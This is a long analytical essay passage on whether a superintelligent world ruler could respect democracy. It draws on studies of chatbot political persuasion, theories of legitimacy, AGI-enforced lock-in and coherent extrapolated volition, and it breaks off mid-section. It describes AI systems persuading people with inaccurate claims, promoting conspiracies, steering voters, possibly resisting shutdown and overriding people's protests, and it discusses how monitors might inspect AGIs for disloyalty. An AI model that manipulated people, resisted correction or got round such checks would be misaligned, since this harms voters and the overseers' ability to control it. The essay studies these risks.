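Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults chat with one of 19 language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT (*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, *Science*, December 2025). The model argued for an assigned position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation. A typical chat lasted nine minutes and moved opinion by about 9 points. The researchers estimated that combining everything that made the models more persuasive would raise this to 15.9 points, and to 26.5 among people who initially disagreed.

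Facts, or claims that looked like facts, were the most persuasive. Models told to use facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average. Training a model with ten times more computing power added about 1.6 points.

Fact-checking rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate, but the share for one version of GPT-4o fell from 78% to 62% when it was told to rely on information. In the most persuasive combinations, about 30% of claims were inaccurate. The falsehoods may have been a by-product of making more claims, because telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive.

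In *Nature* the same week, Hause Lin and colleagues reported tests on real elections. According to The Doctor Will See You Now, they had more than 2,300 Americans, 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles chat with a bot that favored one candidate. Trump supporters moved 3.9 points toward Kamala Harris, roughly four times the effect of traditional advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. Free Malaysia Today's *Studies show AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports shifts of up to 10 points for opposition supporters in Canada and Poland. About one in ten respondents in those two countries changed how they intended to vote, compared with about one in 25 in the United States. Bots told not to use facts were much less persuasive, and bots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims.

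Shifting a few people's views slightly is enough to win a close vote. For example, if one in ten supporters of equal shares changed sides, a 55–45 lead would become a 50.5–49.5 defeat.

The later paper *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared AI with professional persuaders. It found that chatbots raised support for giving illegal immigrants in-state college tuition by 20 percentage points, while a short video by a human advocate raised it by 13.5. Instructing the models to use information made some of them more persuasive but made GPT-4.1 considerably less so.

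Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, matched AI against champion debaters who had picked the issues, prepared for weeks and could win up to £1,000. The AI still moved people 4.6 points further. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them barely helped. Limiting the AI to human length and speed did close the gap. It then made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than the coached debaters. This suggests that these models had an advantage because they could say much more in the same time, not because they understood people better than a good debater does.

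When the same researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the *Science* experiments, a larger share of GPT-4o's effect, between 36% and 42%, remained after one month.

Opinions changed by persuasive conversations fade, but this protects voters less than it seems to, because a ruler could time the conversations for the week before a vote. The result would stand after those opinions had faded.

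A ruler might be able to win a vote without changing anyone's mind. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) used chatbots to get people to sign real petitions, and in their second experiment raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. The methods that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, and the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. A singleton could therefore win the space vote by persuading people who already liked the reserve to turn out.

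### Whether truth has an advantage

If true claims were much more persuasive than false ones, a singleton would find it hard to lead people away from what they would think on reflection. The evidence so far gives limited support to the idea that true claims have this advantage.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then assigned a chatbot to argue for it or against it. Nearly all the theories were false. In the first experiment, arguing against them lowered belief by 12.1 points and arguing for them raised it by 13.6, a difference in size that could easily be chance. People rated the misleading chatbot's arguments as stronger and trusted AI more afterward.

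The honest chatbot moved 16% of people by 40 points or more, compared with 7% for the misleading one. When a second conversation corrected the false claims, belief fell to about 6 points below where it had started. Telling the model to use only accurate arguments made it roughly two-thirds less effective at promoting conspiracies but left it about as effective at debunking them.

People in the debating experiments showed little sign of being able to spot falsehoods unaided. Listeners were about as likely to feel lied to whether a persuader made many inaccurate claims or few, and they found inaccurate claims about as persuasive as accurate ones.

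*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people learn from experience. Participants discussed science, logic and probability questions with an assistant that had been consistently right, consistently wrong or right half the time. When they saw the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the consistently right assistant 67% of the time and the consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the consistently wrong assistant persuaded them 48% of the time and the consistently right one 38%.

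No one could check the result of the space vote against a known correct answer. The vote depends partly on facts, such as whether equal shares would lead to war, but voters would learn the truth only decades later, if ever. It also depends on values, such as whether it is fair to give the living everything and future generations nothing. None of these experiments tested whether people's values move toward what they would endorse on reflection. Someone's reflective view may also depend on which arguments they hear first, and the ruler could choose the order.

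### From one conversation to a singleton

None of the experiments comes close to a singleton's position. In most of them, people were paid to talk once to a stranger for a few minutes, then went back to families, newspapers and political parties that disagreed with one another. In several, they knew they were talking to an AI. People had fairly moderate views on most of the policies. Opinions shifted much less on the American presidential race, on which people had firmer views.

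Outside paid studies, people mostly ignore chatbots that bring up politics. One Democratic firm told CBS News, in *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, that it had sent over 3 million messages in the 2026 midterm campaign and started about 35,000 conversations, or roughly one for every 86 messages.

A singleton would face fewer of these difficulties. It could be people's teacher, their news service and the assistant they consult about everything else, and it could talk to them every day for decades. Nobody has measured whether persuasion builds up over that many conversations.

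The singleton wouldn't need to start the conversation either. Asharq Al-Awsat's *دراسة أميركية* describes a Yale experiment before the 2026 midterms with about 2,500 people who used chatbots at least weekly. Of these, 36% asked for help choosing a Senate candidate. Once users had explained their views, ChatGPT recommended someone in 79% of conversations and Claude in 40%. Only 8% of Americans told the Pew Research Center that they had used chatbots for election information. But the experiment shows how hard it would be for a well-meaning singleton to stay neutral, since it would have to decide what to mention first if billions of people asked it about the two plans.

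The loss of rival voices probably matters most. In today's elections both sides can use persuasive AI, and the *Science* experiments suggest that this needn't be expensive, since extra training made a model small enough to run on a laptop about as persuasive as a much larger one. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues point out that even with equal access, the companies that build the systems could favor one side by choosing which positions their models will argue for. A singleton that controlled all the models could do the same, with no competitor to correct it.

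Nearly everything that protected people in the experiments came from someone other than the persuader. Researchers supplied the corrections, the right answers and the chatbot's real instructions. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that a disclosure of purpose can be trusted only as far as whoever writes it is honest, and they want such disclosures to be open to audit. Under a singleton, the auditors would need their own sources of information and a way to reach the public that the singleton couldn't block.

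The evidence shows that AI systems far short of superintelligence can already move enough people to decide a close vote, and that listeners are poor at defending themselves, though it does not show that anyone could obtain any result they liked. Restraining the AI works better than relying on listeners to resist, as the accuracy instruction did. GPT-5.2, one of the newer models in Costello and colleagues' experiments, almost always refused to promote conspiracies. But whoever controls the singleton would also control its instructions.

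### Domination by a ruler who does nothing wrong

Even if the singleton never misuses its power to shape opinion, answers questions as fairly as it can, and carries out every vote, its people would still be unfree on the republican view of freedom associated with the philosopher Philip Pettit.

Pettit defines freedom as non-domination. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) explains that, on this view, people are dominated if someone has an unchecked capacity to interfere arbitrarily in their lives, even if that person never uses it. The traditional example is a slave with a kind master. The slave may do as he pleases all his life, but only because the master lets him. Voters under a restrained singleton would be in much the same position, since they would get their way only as long as it chose not to change their minds.

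Every government coerces people, so Pettit needs to explain how any government could avoid dominating them. He answers that citizens must share control equally over those in power. This control does little to prevent domination if the ruler can persuade citizens not to use it.

It is less clear that persuasion always counts as interference. A friend who wins every argument honestly doesn't obviously dominate anyone. The republican objection is much stronger against a power to manipulate. But a singleton able to win every argument honestly could very probably also win dishonestly, and its people might be unable to tell the difference.

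John Rawls holds that political power is legitimate only under a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens can endorse, so citizens must be able to assess the reasons for using power. Suppose the singleton favors the reserve because of a forecast that no human could follow. It might offer the public a simpler argument that citizens could assess, but that argument wouldn't be the real reason for the policy.

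Rost separates two cases in which people can't follow a machine's reasoning. They may lack the tools to look inside it, in which case better tools may help. Or the reasoning may be beyond human minds even when laid out in full, and then no tool will make it a public reason. Forcing the machine to use only reasons people can follow would give up much of the advantage that made it attractive as a ruler.

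Jürgen Habermas argues that legitimate law must come from communication among free and equal citizens. If the singleton gave a clear and sound argument for the reserve and everyone accepted it, that might satisfy Rawls, but Habermas could still object that the law came from outside the community of citizens.

Rost agrees with this objection, arguing that a superintelligence doesn't take part in human communication at all. That seems hasty, since a machine that argues in public, answers objections and sometimes changes its mind is taking part in some sense. Equality is harder to achieve, because the two sides of a conversation aren't equals if one can predict and steer the other's replies.

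### Rost's six conditions

Rost thinks these theories share an unstated assumption that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. To find out how much depends on this assumption, Rost sets six conditions for any proposal to give an artificial agent a role in government. A proposal that fails any one of them is inadequate. Rost applies each condition first to an existing institution and then to a superintelligence.

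| Condition | What it asks | Existing institution | With a superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Does the institution have a defensible right to rule? | A secret algorithm that advises judges on sentencing | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Accountability | Can overseers see its reasons, demand answers and impose penalties? | Central banks | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Roman dictators | Depends on technical progress |
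| Non-domination | Can the governed contest and control what it does? | The European Commission | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it act only where lower levels of government can't? | National parliaments' power to object to EU laws | Fails, but better design might help |
| Resilience | Can the wider system survive its failure? | Financial regulation after 2008 | Fails, but better design might help |

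The superintelligence in Rost's example fails four of the six conditions, even though it is much weaker than a singleton. It has a limited job, such as checking that countries keep a treaty, and national governments keep all their other powers. Humans can override it and must renew its mandate regularly. Rost also assumes that it at least tries to do its job.

A central bank can be secretive and still have to answer to legislators, who can eventually replace its leaders, so the other checks still work when one is weak. With a superintelligence, every check requires overseers who can judge its performance independently. If they lose that ability, legitimacy, accountability and non-domination weaken together. The system might also persuade overseers to go along with it even if they understood it perfectly well.

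The limits on the machine's job could disappear without anyone breaking a rule. A legislature might see that it checks treaties well and put it in charge of disease control, then banking, with a proper vote each time. Keeping the machine corrigible is a separate problem. If it can resist shutdown, either its goals must lead it to accept shutdown or its builders need a design that works however clever it is, and nobody has demonstrated such a design. Cincinnatus gave up the Roman dictatorship after sixteen days in 458 BC, but other Romans could have punished him for staying.

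An obvious objection is that Rost's test is biased against a superintelligent ruler. Its conditions come from democratic theory, in which citizens are expected to understand and contest their rulers, so a ruler nobody can understand is bound to fail. Rost replies that the framework gives mixed results for existing institutions, so it doesn't reject everything. That shows the framework can be used to distinguish between human institutions, but not that a ruler far more intelligent than its subjects could ever pass. Rost's better answer is to ask, for each failure, whether the fault lies with the ruler or with the theory. A defender of rule by superintelligence could accept every result in the table and blame the theory.

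### A ruler good enough to need no constraints

That defender might say that we restrict governments because we don't trust them. Fixed rules sometimes give results that everyone agrees are bad, and we put up with this because officials with more discretion would abuse it. We protect some speech that we think has no value because we fear that a censor would go on to ban speech that does. A benevolent superintelligence could make the right exception every time, and people could still find out what was allowed by asking it in advance. On this view, Pettit's complaint is about a danger that no longer exists.

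Like the view of the state as a service provider, this reply assumes that rights and elections are only tools for getting good results. It also assumes that questions like the space vote have a best answer, that the ruler knows it, and that the ruler will stay good.

People can usually treat a government's popularity as some evidence that it is good. Suppose, for illustration, that a good government has a 60% chance of being popular and a bad one has a 20% chance. Learning that a government is popular then triples the odds that it is good. But if a persuasive singleton could make itself popular 95% of the time whether it was good or bad, its popularity would leave those odds unchanged. The same would be true of its election victories and of any citizen's conviction that constraints on it are no longer necessary.

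Better evidence would have to come from a source the ruler couldn't influence. People might inspect a machine's goals before it could influence the inspectors, or keep independent systems running that could examine it afterwards. Either way, they would have to constrain the machine before they could find out whether the constraints were necessary.

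## How founding choices could become permanent

People who lose a democracy today can sometimes get it back, partly because rival states, exiles and foreign examples survive outside their ruler's reach. Nothing is outside a singleton's reach, so if voters lost control of one, or its founders never gave them any, the mistake might last as long as the singleton did.

### How lost democracies come back

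V-Dem, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg that scores countries' political systems, reported in 2025 that most democracies that start sliding toward autocracy collapse. Of the 49 slides since 1994 whose outcome is known, 41 ended in the collapse of democracy, though democracy soon returned after 54% of those collapses. The recoveries usually involved some mix of independent courts, elections, united oppositions and mass protest, and in many cases foreign pressure helped. With the possible exception of Bolivia, no country has regained its earlier level of democracy after a slide that lasted more than ten years.

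*The Myth of Democratic Resilience* (Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr, 2025) found that nearly 90% of the countries that returned to democracy after 1994 failed to keep that level of democracy for five years. The two exceptions, Malawi and Mali, had stopped being democracies by the sixth year. Autocrats leave loyal judges and repressive laws behind, and the democrats who replace them may like the extra powers they inherit. So recovery is uncertain even now, when democrats can draw on people and institutions that the ruler doesn't fully control.

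Bostrom lists the outside pressures that would vanish under a bad singleton. Today a state that ruins its economy may fall behind its competitors, and other states may invade it. Some of its people can leave. Foreign inventions eventually reach it, and its reformers can copy more successful societies. A Cato Institute essay opposes world government mainly because it would leave people nowhere to emigrate.

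Foreign examples also influence rulers. The economist Bryan Caplan argued at Econlib (2005) that totalitarian states depend on finding reliable successors, but have to expose them to demoralizing outside influences or fall dangerously behind their rivals. A totalitarian world government would have no rivals, so it could keep its future leaders ignorant without this risk.

At Econlib in 2008, Caplan gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* puts the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1%, using a calculation it describes as highly simplified. Both figures are guesses, because there has never been a world government.

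### Kant's warning and the federal reply

The worry is much older than AI. In *Toward Perpetual Peace*, Immanuel Kant wanted to base the law of nations on "a federation of free states" rather than on a single power that had absorbed the others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006), he feared that laws would lose force as a government's range grew, and that a "soulless despotism" would follow and finally lapse into anarchy. John Rawls agreed, predicting that a world government would be either a global despotism or a fragile empire torn by civil wars.

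Half of this prediction can't apply to a singleton, because a government that frequent civil wars could tear apart would not be one. The predicted despotism could still occur, but without the collapse that might have ended it.

Kant also had reasons for expecting despotism, two of which Fang (2024) reconstructs in *Kant on the Despotic Danger of a World State*. First, rulers who may have to fight a war need wealth, so they have to leave merchants and manufacturers some freedom. A world state faces no wars with other states, so its ruler has less reason to allow that freedom. Second, Kant relied on public argument to restrain rulers, but citizens of a world state would find its affairs too remote to argue about.

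The point about war fits the earlier model of obedience, since rival states make people's cooperation more valuable to a ruler. The point about remoteness is weaker, since people argue passionately about distant wars and foreign elections. However, Fang cites research showing that political participation falls as communities get larger.

Some scholars think Kant was less hostile to world government than this. Kleingeld argues in *Approaching Perpetual Peace* that Kant defended a league of states but kept a world federation as his ideal, and that his objection was to uniting the world by force. Fang answers that a state can begin in violence and still be governed well later, so the way it formed can't be what makes it despotic.

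Defenders of world government reply that it need not be centralized. Koenig-Archibugi argues that a single world government need not bring tyranny. The philosopher Thomas Pogge would give a world government final authority over some matters and states final authority over others. The political scientist Alexander Wendt thinks a world state could leave culture, the economy and local politics alone, and even let countries keep their armies. Bostrom similarly suggests that a good singleton might deliberately preserve a variety of societies inside itself.

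A federation like this would restore several of the lost pressures. People could move from a badly governed province to a better one, and reformers could point to the better one as proof that their ideas worked. But if the center could abolish the provinces at will, these pressures would last only as long as it wanted them. Federations usually guard against this with a constitution that, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on federalism, neither the members nor the common government can alter alone.

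If the provinces had enough weapons to defend their guaranteed rights against the center, the world might no longer have a single agency at the top. If they had no weapons, the guarantee would depend on the center's willingness to keep it, or on machines that enforced it against everyone. A federation could be a singleton and still protect its members if no one could command its forces without the consent of several levels of government. That arrangement would keep rivals inside the singleton, and it would be hard to rebuild if anyone dismantled it.

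### A model with two states

Some arithmetic shows how much recovery matters. Suppose that voters who control a government lose control in any given year with chance h, and that voters who have lost it regain it with chance r. In the long run, they will be in control for this share of the time:

r / (h + r)

The formula holds because losses and recoveries eventually balance. If voters are in control for a share s of the time, then s × h = (1 − s) × r, and solving for s gives the formula.

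If h is 1% and r is 4%, each period of control lasts 100 years on average and each interruption lasts 25, so voters are in control 80% of the time. How a country started has little effect after a century. By then, a country that started under a dictator has a 79.5% chance of being under its voters' control, compared with 80.1% for one that started as a democracy.

If r is zero, voters who lose control never get it back. The chance that they still have control after t years is then (1 − h)<sup>t</sup>, so the long-run share falls to zero for any fixed h above zero.

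| Yearly chance of losing control | Time | Chance that voters are still in control |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 years | 37% |
| 0.01% | 1,000 years | 90% |
| 0.01% | 10,000 years | 37% |

The reserve in the space vote lasts ten thousand years. For voters to have an even chance of keeping control for a million years, h would have to be about 1 in 1.4 million.

Political scientists have applied larger versions of this model to real countries. Mainwaring and Pérez-Liñán (2014), in *Long-Run Equilibrium for the Proportion of Competitive Regimes*, derive a similar formula that also allows for semi-democracies. Klimm (2022), in *Quantifying the 'end of history' through a Bayesian Markov-chain approach*, sorted the governments of 193 countries from 1800 to 2018 into 21 grades and estimated the yearly chance of moving from each grade to every other. At those rates, 46% of countries would be full democracies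 in the long run, 26% partial democracies and 28% autocracies. The median full democracy would take 244 years to become an autocracy, and the median full autocracy would take 69 years to become a democracy.

Those lifetimes imply yearly chances of about 0.3% for h and about 1% for r. Under the two-state formula, voters are then in control 78% of the time, close to the 72% of countries that are full or partial democracies in Klimm's more detailed model.

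But this work can't show whether permanent dictatorship is possible, because Klimm's method gives every regime change a probability above zero. The method also assumes that a country's prospects depend only on its present grade. Klimm's tests supported that assumption, but V-Dem's ten-year threshold suggests that r shrinks as an autocracy gets older.

An estimate published by Good Authority suggests how low h could go in practice. It put the yearly risk of democratic breakdown in the United States at almost 1 in 25 at times in the nineteenth century and below 1 in 3,000 by 2016. If the risk stayed at 1 in 3,000 and no recovery were possible, democracy would have a 72% chance of surviving for 1,000 years and less than a 4% chance of surviving for 10,000. Even the 1 in 3,000 figure may be too low, as *Democracy's Troubles Should Be No Surprise* (2026) argues that deeper historical analysis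 would have revealed the danger of backsliding, particularly in the United States.

Forming a singleton would remove foreign invasion as a cause of breakdown but would barely lower h. In *Is democracy in danger?*, Treisman (2021) classified past breakdowns and found that, on one standard measure, elected leaders had caused 49% and coups 44%, with civil wars and invasions making up the rest. A world republic could still lose its democracy to its own president or army, and it would lack many of the forces that make r positive.

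### How AGI could preserve a set of values

Past rulers who wanted their values to last forever failed because they died, their successors disagreed with them, or someone overthrew them. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that AGI could remove all these obstacles. They think people could use it to build institutions that pursue almost any values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

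They call this lock-in. By their definition, a feature of the world locks in when its long-run fate, uncertain until then, becomes much more predictable. They don't require change to be impossible, since it is often unclear what counts as possible for beings designed to dislike change. The definition therefore covers a ruler who could change course but almost certainly never will. It also covers a public that keeps its vote but will never use it to bring back slavery, so lock-in doesn't always take authority away from voters.

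Suppose the founders of a singleton choose equal shares in the space vote and want that principle to last for a million years. They first need to store it in enough detail. A sentence in a charter would leave many questions open, such as whether a digital copy of a person gets a separate share, or whether someone can sell a share they haven't yet seen. The founders could instead spend years explaining their principle to an AGI and working through odd cases with it, then store the AGI. Later generations could ask it how the principle applies to a new technology, which we can't ask the writers of the Bible. If people learn to emulate whole brains on computers, the founders could store emulations of themselves.

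Digital storage can be extremely accurate because computers can compare copies and correct any that differ from the majority. Suppose each copy of a digit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, independently of the others. A majority of three copies will then be wrong about 3 times in a million, and a majority of five about once in 100 million. One meteor could destroy every copy in the same building, so the founders would spread copies around the world and replace any that were lost.

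Even with perfect storage, an AGI has to keep learning to do its job, and learning might shift its values if they are mixed in with everything else it knows, as they seem to be in people. An institution could deal with this by frequently resetting its AGIs to an earlier, thoroughly tested state. Less experienced copies could supervise systems that need long experience. Many copies with slightly different histories could vote on important decisions, which would cancel out random changes. The institution could also put its AGIs through simulated crises and inspect their internal workings for signs of disloyalty.

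The institution must then apply the stored values to situations the founders never imagined. It could run an untouched copy of the original AGI, tell it only what it needed to know, and ask for a ruling. Since the ruling might depend on how someone summarized the facts, the institution could run many copies, give each a different summary, and let them argue. If they still disagreed, it could choose a safe option and avoid the question from then on. A very cautious institution could forbid whole areas of philosophy, so even an incoherent set of values might survive because nobody was allowed to think it through.

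Enforcement depends on the institution already being dominant, an assumption Goldstein and Salib question. With loyal AGIs, the institution would not need people, and in principle it could assign an AGI to watch each person. Finnveden and colleagues expect much less would be enough, perhaps just preventing others from building extremely destructive weapons or settling space without permission. Natural disasters would not threaten the institution much, because it would have backups everywhere and could survive without sunlight.

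Each step addresses a real cause of past instability, but the argument shows at most what people could build, not what they will build. Finnveden and colleagues are confident about the storage and about a dominant institution's ability to defend itself. They are less confident about alignment and drift, where they know of no decisive objection but can't rule out every source of change. They suspect that failing to solve alignment, which nobody has yet done, would lead to rule by misaligned AI rather than a return to ordinary politics.

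They are most confident about a society that lasts for millions of years on Earth, because it could give up growth and discovery altogether. Over longer periods, it might meet aliens as powerful as itself, and it would eventually run out of usable resources. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could be stable for a trillion years. It is also possible that all institutions willing to do philosophy would end up with similar values, in which case the founders' choice would matter only if they banned philosophy.

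These mechanisms could still leave voters in control. One of the paper's examples of a goal that people could preserve is ensuring that future decisions are democratic. An institution that can stop every revolution could still let people change it by voting.

The methods for catching drift are more troubling for voters. One is to give an earlier version of the AGI a summary of what the current version believes and see whether it objects. If people in 1700 could have applied that test to our views on slavery, religion and the role of women, many would have concluded that something had corrupted us. An institution that uses the test can't tell moral progress from corruption unless its founders told it what progress would look like. For voters to keep authority over values, the founders must instruct the institution to treat a fair vote as a legitimate change even when the original AGI would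 have voted the other way.

### MacAskill's other routes to permanence

The philosopher William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), argues that permanent choices are fairly likely within our lifetimes. He is answering the objection that the effects of attempts to improve the far future will fade, as the effect of the starting point does in the two-state model when r is 4%. He says constant upheaval in the past doesn't show that upheaval will continue, because a roulette ball also bounces unpredictably until it settles in a slot.

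One of his mechanisms is an AGI that enforces a constitution. He compares it to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton whenever Americans disagree about what the US Constitution means. Other technologies could make values last even without a constitution. If rulers stopped aging, or copied their minds into computers, their values would no longer die with them. People might also learn to edit their own beliefs, and a zealot could then become permanently certain of a religion.

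It isn't clear how much a ruler's immortality would help make founding choices permanent. Caplan thinks succession was by far the largest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and China. But *AGI and Lock-in* also mentions an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without aging, apparently because most lose power in other ways first. Aging would matter more under a singleton that had closed off those other ways.

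Designing new people is the mechanism that bears most directly on elections. Most future beings will probably be AIs, and their makers will choose what those AIs want. A dictator who designed every citizen to be loyal would not need to spy on them and could safely hold elections. A democracy could do something similar with good intentions. If each generation of voters designed the next to share its morals, the first generation's values might govern forever without anyone rigging a vote or breaking a law. Moral progress may need new people whose elders have not chosen their opinions in advance.

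MacAskill also expects fewer disruptions. Once people have invented everything they can, new technology will stop upsetting the balance of power, and a world government would face no foreign rivals. Even without a world government, settling space could make the division of power permanent if star systems turn out to be much easier to defend than to attack, because whoever got a system first could keep it. A reader of his summary objected that immortal institutions with conflicting values would keep competing and evolving. That objection is good for a world with many powers and easy conquest, but it is weaker if defense is easy and weakest under a singleton.

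If voters choose equal shares in the space vote and settlers then occupy star systems that nobody can retake, later voters can't change the division even if the charter lets them. The reserve would leave the stars available for a different decision, provided voters could end it early.

A regime could also become permanent gradually. MacAskill imagines a world government that can secure its power for ten years, uses those years to secure the next twenty, and uses those to secure the next forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The point of no return could therefore come before anyone knows how to make a regime permanent.

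The same process could help voters. The two-state model leads to certain loss only because h stays the same. If h starts at 0.1% a year and halves every century, with no recovery possible, voters have about an 82% chance of keeping control forever, because the total risk over all future centuries is only twice the risk of the first. A democracy that kept getting safer could survive without any way of recovering, but its early centuries would have to be very safe.

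MacAskill estimates that the variance in how good the future might be, meaning how widely the possible outcomes are spread, will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI takeover. Most of the uncertainty would remain. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, he puts the chance that AI will set off an explosion of technological progress within ten years at over 1 in 3. These are one philosopher's judgments, and the figure of a third is not based on a calculation. The case that someone will try to make their choices permanent is stronger. Rulers have often purged their opponents to hold on to power, and even well-meaning people may think it reckless to leave the future open to a fascist takeover.

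### Protecting democracy without freezing it

Even founders committed to democracy could make a bad choice permanent. If they let voters abolish elections, voters might eventually do so, and under a singleton they might never get elections back. But a permanent ban on abolishing elections would stop people from adopting a better way to govern themselves if they discovered one. For example, the founders of a world republic in 1800 might have entrenched a system in which only men could vote, believing that they were protecting democracy.

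One answer is to make important changes difficult but not impossible. A two-thirds rule stops a 60% majority from abolishing elections in a panic, but it also stops a 60% majority from making an improvement. Requiring a delay is a better way to block panics while letting lasting reforms through. Suppose a panic has a 5% chance of carrying a vote to end elections, and the charter requires two such votes twenty years apart. If the panics are independent, the chance that both votes pass is 0.25%. A reform that people steadily want, with a 90% chance of winning each vote, still has an 81% chance of passing both.

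Delay would also help against persuasion, since most of the effect of the AI conversations in the debating experiments had faded within months. But it would not stop a ruler who could keep persuading people for twenty years. And rules about amendments don't help if the people in charge of the singleton's forces ignore them.

Founders could also give the charter an expiry date. Thomas Jefferson suggested to Madison in 1789 that every constitution should lapse after nineteen years, so that one generation could not bind the next. An AGI could make the expiry credible by enforcing the charter until a certain date and then stopping. MacAskill mentions that countries might want AGI-enforced treaties that need not last indefinitely. Founders who were unsure of their values could begin with a temporary charter, as some proposals for an AGI project do.

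If the enforcing AGI stops when the charter expires, whoever has the most power at that moment can write the next one. Expiry therefore lets voters regularly correct the founders' choices, but it also gives an aspiring dictator regular chances to take over. A dictator who won would write a charter that didn't expire, so only democratic charters would be temporary. A safer version would keep elections and basic rights in force until voters approved a replacement, but then those protections would not really expire.

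Finnveden and colleagues suggest a third approach, in which an institution would resist every source of change except a few that its founders endorse, such as voting or moral reflection. The founders would make only the power to revise permanent. An AGI would protect the vote from coups and fraud but would neither defend nor oppose equal shares.

This is the best of the three, because it protects the ability to correct mistakes without requiring the founders to be right about much else. The founders would still have to define a fair vote, including who may take part and how much persuasion to allow, and a bad definition could entrench a fake democracy.

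The founders would also have to say whether voters may give up voting. A sensible rule might let voters replace elections with any procedure that later people could undo. Voters could then try government by lottery or by expert panel, but they could not hand permanent control to a dictator, or to a machine that would work out humanity's wishes once and act on them forever.

Such a rule would still block some good permanent promises. People may want to promise a minority that nobody will ever vote away its rights, or to ban forever any weapon that could end civilization with a single use. These promises are worth less to the people who depend on them if any later majority can cancel them. A charter could permanently protect a short list of such promises, but the founders might choose the wrong ones.

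No charter can make every decision reversible. If the singleton launches ships at close to the speed of light, voters who change their minds a year later can't catch them. Protecting the power to revise would also mean delaying some actions until people had time to reconsider, and the delay would be a loss for everyone who wanted the ships to leave.

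## Acting on what people would want instead of what they vote for

A singleton could ignore how people voted and still try to serve them, by working out what they would have wanted if they had understood the choice. In the space vote, this might undo the effects of a dishonest campaign and keep voters from launching ships that they would soon want back.

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) turned this idea into a goal for a superintelligent AI. He uses "volition" to mean what someone would want with a better understanding, and "extrapolating" it means predicting it from what the person is like now. He had in mind a machine that nobody could overrule, so coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is also an answer to who should instruct a singleton.

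### Fred and the two boxes

Suppose Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. A friend who knows this and hands him box A has done what Fred said without helping him. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is box A but his volition is box B, because he would have chosen box B if he had known where the diamond was.

The friend could tell Fred where the diamond is, open the boxes and let him look, hand over box B without asking, or quietly move the diamond into box A. Fred gets the diamond every time, but he chooses it knowingly only if the friend tells him or lets him look. Much of the dispute over whether CEV is democratic is about this difference.

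Most political questions are harder than the one about the boxes. Suppose Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and we ask him what goals he would give a superintelligence. He would need years of education to answer, and today's Fred might not recognize the person he would be by then.

Three rough measures show how far to trust such a prediction. Spread is unpredictability. If Fred has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow and nothing more can be known, his volition has spread. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when Fred would turn down a banana but complain if he didn't get one. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the volition to Fred as he is now. At a short distance he would readily agree, at a medium distance he would need long education and argument before the answer seemed obvious, and at a long distance he would find it incomprehensible.

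Yudkowsky thinks people should stay close to one another's stated wishes when they help, because they predict badly and like to meddle. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, others should accept his decision, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests. But Yudkowsky makes an exception for a superintelligence, which he compares to a genie. A genie that warned Fred his wish was deadly, then granted it because Fred insisted, would not be helping him. The exception is reasonable if the machine predicts well and has no urge to meddle, but people would need to establish both before letting it override their protests.

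### The four conditions

Under CEV, the machine predicts what humanity would want if four things were true of everyone.

People would know more, as Fred would if he knew where the diamond was. In the space vote, they would know whether equal shares would lead to war.

People would think faster, which for Yudkowsky includes thinking better. Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might find a much simpler way after thinking for another week.

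To work out a person's volition, the machine considers what they would want if they were more like the person they wish they were. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is doing it because Steve hurts others. The machine examines Fred's mind and finds that he simply hates Steve, but also that he believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow his hatred. Without it, his plan would horrify him, so his volition does not include the murder.

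Finally, they would have grown up farther together. People change one another's minds, so the machine would have to predict how they would argue with and influence one another over many years, rather than how each would reflect alone.

The conditions also apply to the method, so the machine leaves out any desire that Fred would not want to count toward his volition.

Few people would mind if a machine corrected for their factual mistakes. Predicting what they would want if they were the people they wish they were is more contentious, because someone might wish to be more ruthless. Yudkowsky guessed that most people want to be kinder, but he called the intuition behind this guess worthless as evidence.

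### Adding up billions of wishes

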